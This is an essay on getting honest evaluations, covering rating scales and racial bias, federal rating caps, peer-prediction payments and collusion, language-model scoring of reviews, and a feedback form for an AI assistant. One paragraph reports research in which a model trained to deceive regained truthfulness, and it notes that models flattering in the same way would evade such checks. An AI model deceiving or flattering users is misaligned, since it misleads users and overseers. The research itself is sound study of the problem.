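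### Two points instead of five

In *Scale dichotomization reduces customer racial discrimination and income inequality*, Botelho, Jun and colleagues (2025) studied a home-services platform that switched from five stars to thumbs up or down without announcing it, which seems like the opposite of what Garg and Johari did. Under the five-star scale, customers were less likely to give five stars to non-White workers than to White ones. The platform used ratings to calculate pay, and non-White workers earned 91 cents for every dollar that White workers earned. After the switch, the researchers no longer found racial disparities in ratings or income.

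*A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings* suggests that the two-point scale made customers focus on whether the worker had done a good job, leaving less room for a slight, perhaps unconscious, preference to turn a five into a four. In other experiments, the researchers kept the five-star scale but told some participants to consider only whether the work was good or bad. Among participants with stronger racist beliefs, those who got this instruction rated non-White workers more favourably than those who didn't.

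The shorter scale may hide some biased judgments instead of changing them. A customer who would have given one worker five stars and another four can give both a thumbs up while still preferring the first. This protects the second worker's pay but doesn't make the rating franker. A customer who gives five stars out of politeness will presumably give a thumbs up for the same reason.

How much information the platform loses depends on how customers used the five stars. Murray, writing for Rice University's business school, reports that 85% of customers already gave the maximum, so the old scale gave little information about which workers were excellent. Garg and Johari's scales would give more, but might also bring back the fine distinctions in which bias can show. For cases that need more detail, the researchers themselves suggest asking several two-point questions about well-defined criteria.

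A scale anchored in described behaviour works similarly. Its designer could ask clients whether a freelancer's report arrived by the agreed date, up to two days late or later than that, instead of whether the freelancer was "reliable". A kind client can call a late freelancer "fairly reliable", but would have to lie to say the report came on time. The method works less well for qualities such as originality, which are hard to describe as behaviour, and it misses any fault the designer didn't think to list.

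### Rankings and comparisons

Ranking keeps evaluations from bunching at the top, because a client who must rank three reports can't put them all first. But a client who feels sorry for one freelancer can still move that person's report up.

Comparing two reports at a time is easier than ranking a long list, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from three for three reports to 190 for 20. Both methods also require an evaluator who has seen more than one piece of work, which rules out a client who has hired only one freelancer.

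Rankings, like the comparisons used to train reward models, show which options are better than others but not whether any of them is good enough. The best of three dangerous bridge designs still comes first. If evaluators also have to rank a fixed point, such as "the minimum I would pay for", they can place all three designs below it.

### Quotas for high ratings

A forced distribution fixes the share of people who can receive each rating. The United States government used to forbid this practice for its employees but now uses a version of it. Bloomberg Government's *Federal HR Office Moves to Curb High Scores for Senior Staff* (2025) reports that 96% of senior executives got top ratings in 2023, and less than 1% were rated below "fully successful". Nearly half of all federal employees received the highest rating in fiscal 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal Workers Get Tougher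 Reviews, Fewer Job Protections*.

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, lifted the ban for most other staff in August 2026. Its director, Kupor, wrote in the memo announcing the change that OPM can now also require agencies to follow a standard distribution (*Issuance of Regulations on Performance Appraisal*, 2026). In September OPM capped high ratings at 40%, a limit it described as "a ceiling, not a target" (Federal News Network, *OPM sets 40% cap on high performance ratings for federal employees*, 2026). The cap is stricter than it sounds because it covers the top two ratings together (Newhouse, *$25,000 bonuses for top-performing feds?*, 2026), and nearly half of employees used to get the top rating alone.

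A ceiling is better than a target for a weak group, because the manager doesn't have to call anybody outstanding. It doesn't help a strong group. Suppose that exactly 40% of an agency's staff deserve a high rating, that the agency assigns all its staff at random to teams of ten, and that each team may give at most four high ratings. About 37% of teams will have more than four deserving people, and about 15% of all deserving employees will miss out, even though the cap is right for the agency as a whole. Applying the cap to larger groups would reduce this error, but somebody would then have to compare employees who work for different managers.

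Officials don't deny that this happens. Heckman (2026), in *IRS says it needs top performers*, reports that a division of the tax agency warned staff against "deliberately choosing mediocrity" if they got lower ratings this year. According to the article's full headline, some won't get the ratings they deserve. In *‘A rushed and complicated system.’* (2026), Heckman reports that the limit has managers "playing a numbers game" and could set teammates against each other. Wagner (2026), in *‘It’s The Price is Right’*, reports a whistleblower's account that the immigration agency USCIS had imposed a forced distribution months before the ban ended, and calls the resulting ratings artificially deflated.

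OPM argues that standardised distributions can quickly improve an organisation's performance, but that would not show that they make managers candid. A manager with six outstanding employees and only four high ratings to give has to misreport two judgments. The manager can also blame the quota, since "I wanted to give you the top rating, but the cap wouldn't let me" spares everyone's feelings whether or not it is true. Written comments could stay warm while ratings fall, which would widen the gap between them. College grade caps carry much the same risks.

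### Paying evaluators to agree

Peer prediction tries to reward honesty when nobody can check whether an opinion is right. It rewards an evaluator whose report helps predict what another evaluator says about the same thing. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed the original method in 2005, and Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*.

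Suppose two clients, Mia and Tom, read the same market report without talking to each other, and each writes either "good" or "poor". From past reports, the platform knows that when one client privately thinks a report is good, there is an 80% chance that the other does too. When one thinks it is poor, there is still a 30% chance that the other thinks it is good. The platform turns Mia's answer into a prediction of Tom's and pays her

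payment = $2 + ln(probability that the prediction gave to Tom's actual answer)

If Mia writes "poor", the prediction gives Tom a 70% chance of writing "poor". If he does, she gets $2 + ln 0.7, or $1.64. If he writes "good", she gets $2 + ln 0.3, or $0.80. Averaging over what Tom is likely to say, and assuming he is honest, Mia can expect these payments:

| Mia's private judgment | If she writes "good" | If she writes "poor" |
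|---|---|---|
| Good | $1.50 | $0.97 |
| Poor | $0.81 | $1.39 |

Mia earns more by being honest in both rows because the logarithm is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the highest expected score by giving the true probabilities. The platform gets the right probabilities for Tom only if Mia reports her real opinion.

The payment has to outweigh Mia's reasons for being kind. If her honest rating is "poor", she earns 58 cents more by writing that than by writing "good". If she would give up $2 to avoid hurting the freelancer, the platform would need to multiply the logarithm by about 3.5 to make honesty worthwhile for her.

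The calculation also assumes that Mia cares only about her average payment. If she wants to reach a particular total, for instance to win a bonus, a dishonest report could improve her chances. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, therefore ask for a stronger guarantee, that honesty gives the best chance of reaching any given total. They found that no existing method naturally met this standard without strong assumptions, and designed one that does when there are only two possible judgments.

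*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Yu, 2026) extends the stronger guarantee to rankings. The payment depends on how many pairs two evaluators put in the same order. If Mia ranks three reports A, B, C and Tom ranks them A, C, B, they agree on two pairs and disagree on one, which gives a score of (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. Yu proves that honest ranking is the best strategy under several standard models of how people's rankings vary. The method suits evaluators who have to reduce a detailed opinion to a simple order. Earlier methods gave them no incentive to do this truthfully. Yu tested the method on simulated rankings and a dataset of sushi preferences, so its effect on evaluators with a reason to be polite is still unknown.

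### How agreement can reward politeness

Honesty is Mia's best choice only if Tom is honest. If she expects him to write "good" about everything, she should do the same. Each of them then gets $2 + ln 0.8, or $1.78, every time, so two clients who agree never to criticise anybody earn more than two honest ones, who average $1.46.

Later methods reduce this problem by subtracting what the platform could have predicted without Mia's report. If everybody writes "good", her report adds nothing to the prediction, so she earns nothing beyond the basic payment. If both clients reported honestly, they would earn an average of 13 cents each. The subtraction works only if the platform bases its predictions on how clients actually behave. If it keeps assuming that 60% of reports will be "good", as they would be from honest clients, a client earns 29 cents when everybody writes "good".

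Subtraction can't prevent a subtler convention. Suppose half of all reports arrive on time, and Mia and Tom both write "good" about those and "poor" about the rest, without reading any of them. Their answers vary from report to report but always match, so each client's answer predicts the other's. Each client earns 69 cents (ln 2), more than five times what honest readers earn.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that this problem is general. If all evaluators can easily observe some feature, such as an essay's length or grammar, no method that uses only their reports, with no information about how their opinions are distributed, can guarantee that honest reports earn the most. Politeness can give evaluators a shared convention for what to report. If referees customarily praise the clarity of a well-presented paper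 and leave doubts about its importance to the editor, their reports will predict one another well without revealing those doubts.

A consistent code is less harmful. If everyone writes "could be clearer" to mean "muddled", the phrase still distinguishes muddled reports from clear ones, so it predicts other reviews just as well. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) proves for one scoring rule that a complete, consistent relabelling of the answers scores exactly as well as the truth. The payment therefore gives reviewers no reason to write plainly, and an outsider would still need to learn the code, as with German employment references.

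Gao and colleagues cite several laboratory studies in which participants reported truthfully and another in which they colluded on uninformative answers. They recommend having a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant, check a random sample of reports. Evaluators whose reports are checked are paid for agreeing with the trusted evaluator, and the rest get a fixed amount. This scheme needs fewer checks than combining trusted reports with peer prediction, under a condition met by every applicable method they knew of. It would draw out candour only if the trusted evaluator were candid too.

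The comparison must also be with something related to what the evaluator saw. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes an attempt to design payments for honest grading with the help of language models, which an internal reviewer rejected. If the score doesn't depend on the grader's own observations, giving everyone the same grade pays at least as well as grading honestly.

### Scoring written reviews

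The original method requires an estimate of how often one answer accompanies another. This can be estimated for answers like "good" and "poor" but not for a page of text, because hardly any two reviews are the same. Lu and colleagues use a language model to supply the probabilities. They give the model one person's review, and the first reviewer's score is the logarithm of the probability that the model then assigns to a second person's review.

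Two reviews can resemble each other for uninteresting reasons, such as a similar style, so the researchers first have a model rewrite each review in a standard form and remove superficial content. A second version of the method also shows the predicting model the paper's abstract, so that a reviewer gains little by repeating it.

They tested the method on 911 reviews of 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2020, and on reviews of 1,000 restaurants on Yelp. Deleting every other sentence of a review lowered its average score. This suggests that a reviewer who left out criticism would lose money if another reviewer mentioned it. But if both left it out, neither would lose anything.

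Replacing a human review of an ICLR paper with one by GPT-4 or the weaker GPT-3.5 also lowered the average score. For GPT-4, the average fall was 2.9 points, with a standard deviation of 20.5 across papers. If the differences follow a bell curve, as Lu and colleagues found they roughly do, the human review would score higher than GPT-4's only about 56% of the time. Showing the model the abstract raises this to about 64%. Payment for a single review would therefore depend largely on chance, though this would average out for someone who wrote many. Current models write better reviews than GPT-4 did, so their reviews would be even harder to distinguish from human ones.

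These experiments scored existing reviews, so they show whether the method detects missing content, not whether payments make people franker. The rewriting may also remove doubt along with politeness. If "the sample may be too small" becomes "small sample", a reviewer can't earn a higher score by making clear whether "may" expressed doubt or was just polite.

Later research has tried to make such scores harder to manipulate. Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, subtract what the model could predict without the first review. Padding a review with meaningless sentences raised its score when GPT-4o judged it directly, but not under their method. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (2025) notes that invented comments can earn a higher expected score even when a language model compares students' reviews with an instructor's.

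*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies the idea to language models' answers. A small model measures how much one answer helps it predict another, and training favours the answers that help most. This recovered most of the truthfulness that a model had lost when the researchers trained it to deceive. The main guarantee assumes that all the models start with the same beliefs about likely answers, but the researchers also prove that a large and varied group of models can approximately make up for differences in those beliefs. Models that had all learned to flatter in the same way would be a harder case, because their answers would predict one another well.

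### A feedback form for an AI assistant

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to turn meeting notes into a list of tasks with deadlines. The answer looks neat, but several deadlines are wrong. The form below combines four kinds of question and shows a second answer to the same request beside the original.

| Question | This user's reply | What the developer learns |
|---|---|---|
| "Did you find a wrong fact, something missing or an ignored instruction? Where?" (or "None" or "I didn't check") | "Wrong fact: three of the deadlines" | What to fix |
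| "Which answer would you rather have received?" | The original | Which answer is better |
| "Could you use the one you preferred?" (as it was, after small changes, only after redoing most of it, or not at all) | "Only after redoing most of it" | Whether the better answer was good enough |
| "Anything else?" | "Thanks, this is great!" | Anything the other questions missed |

A program that scored only the comment's tone would record a success, and one that used only the comparison would train the assistant to produce more answers like the original. But the third reply shows that both answers failed, and the first shows why. The developer should therefore treat the original as the better of two unacceptable answers and use the correction to the deadlines to improve it.

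Some parts of the form have more evidence behind them than others. Garg and Johari's trial supports describing each level in words, but it involved clients rating people, and its clearest benefit was separating good work from excellent work. We can only guess whether the same approach would get users to admit that an answer was unusable. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiments support asking for a specific fault, since complaints about an answer helped models fix it. The case for asking users to compare two answers is mathematical, since politeness cancels out if users are equally kind about both.

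The combination of questions, their order and the "I didn't check" option are proposals. The option is included because a user who hasn't noticed a mistake can be sincerely satisfied. Four questions may be too many, since most users give no explicit feedback. A developer could show most people only the question about use, and ask a small random group to fill in the whole form.

Paying users for agreeing with each other would work poorly here, because two people rarely make the same request and both could just praise a neat layout. Checking a random sample is more promising. Trained reviewers could compare each task list with its meeting notes to see whether users who reported no wrong facts had missed any.
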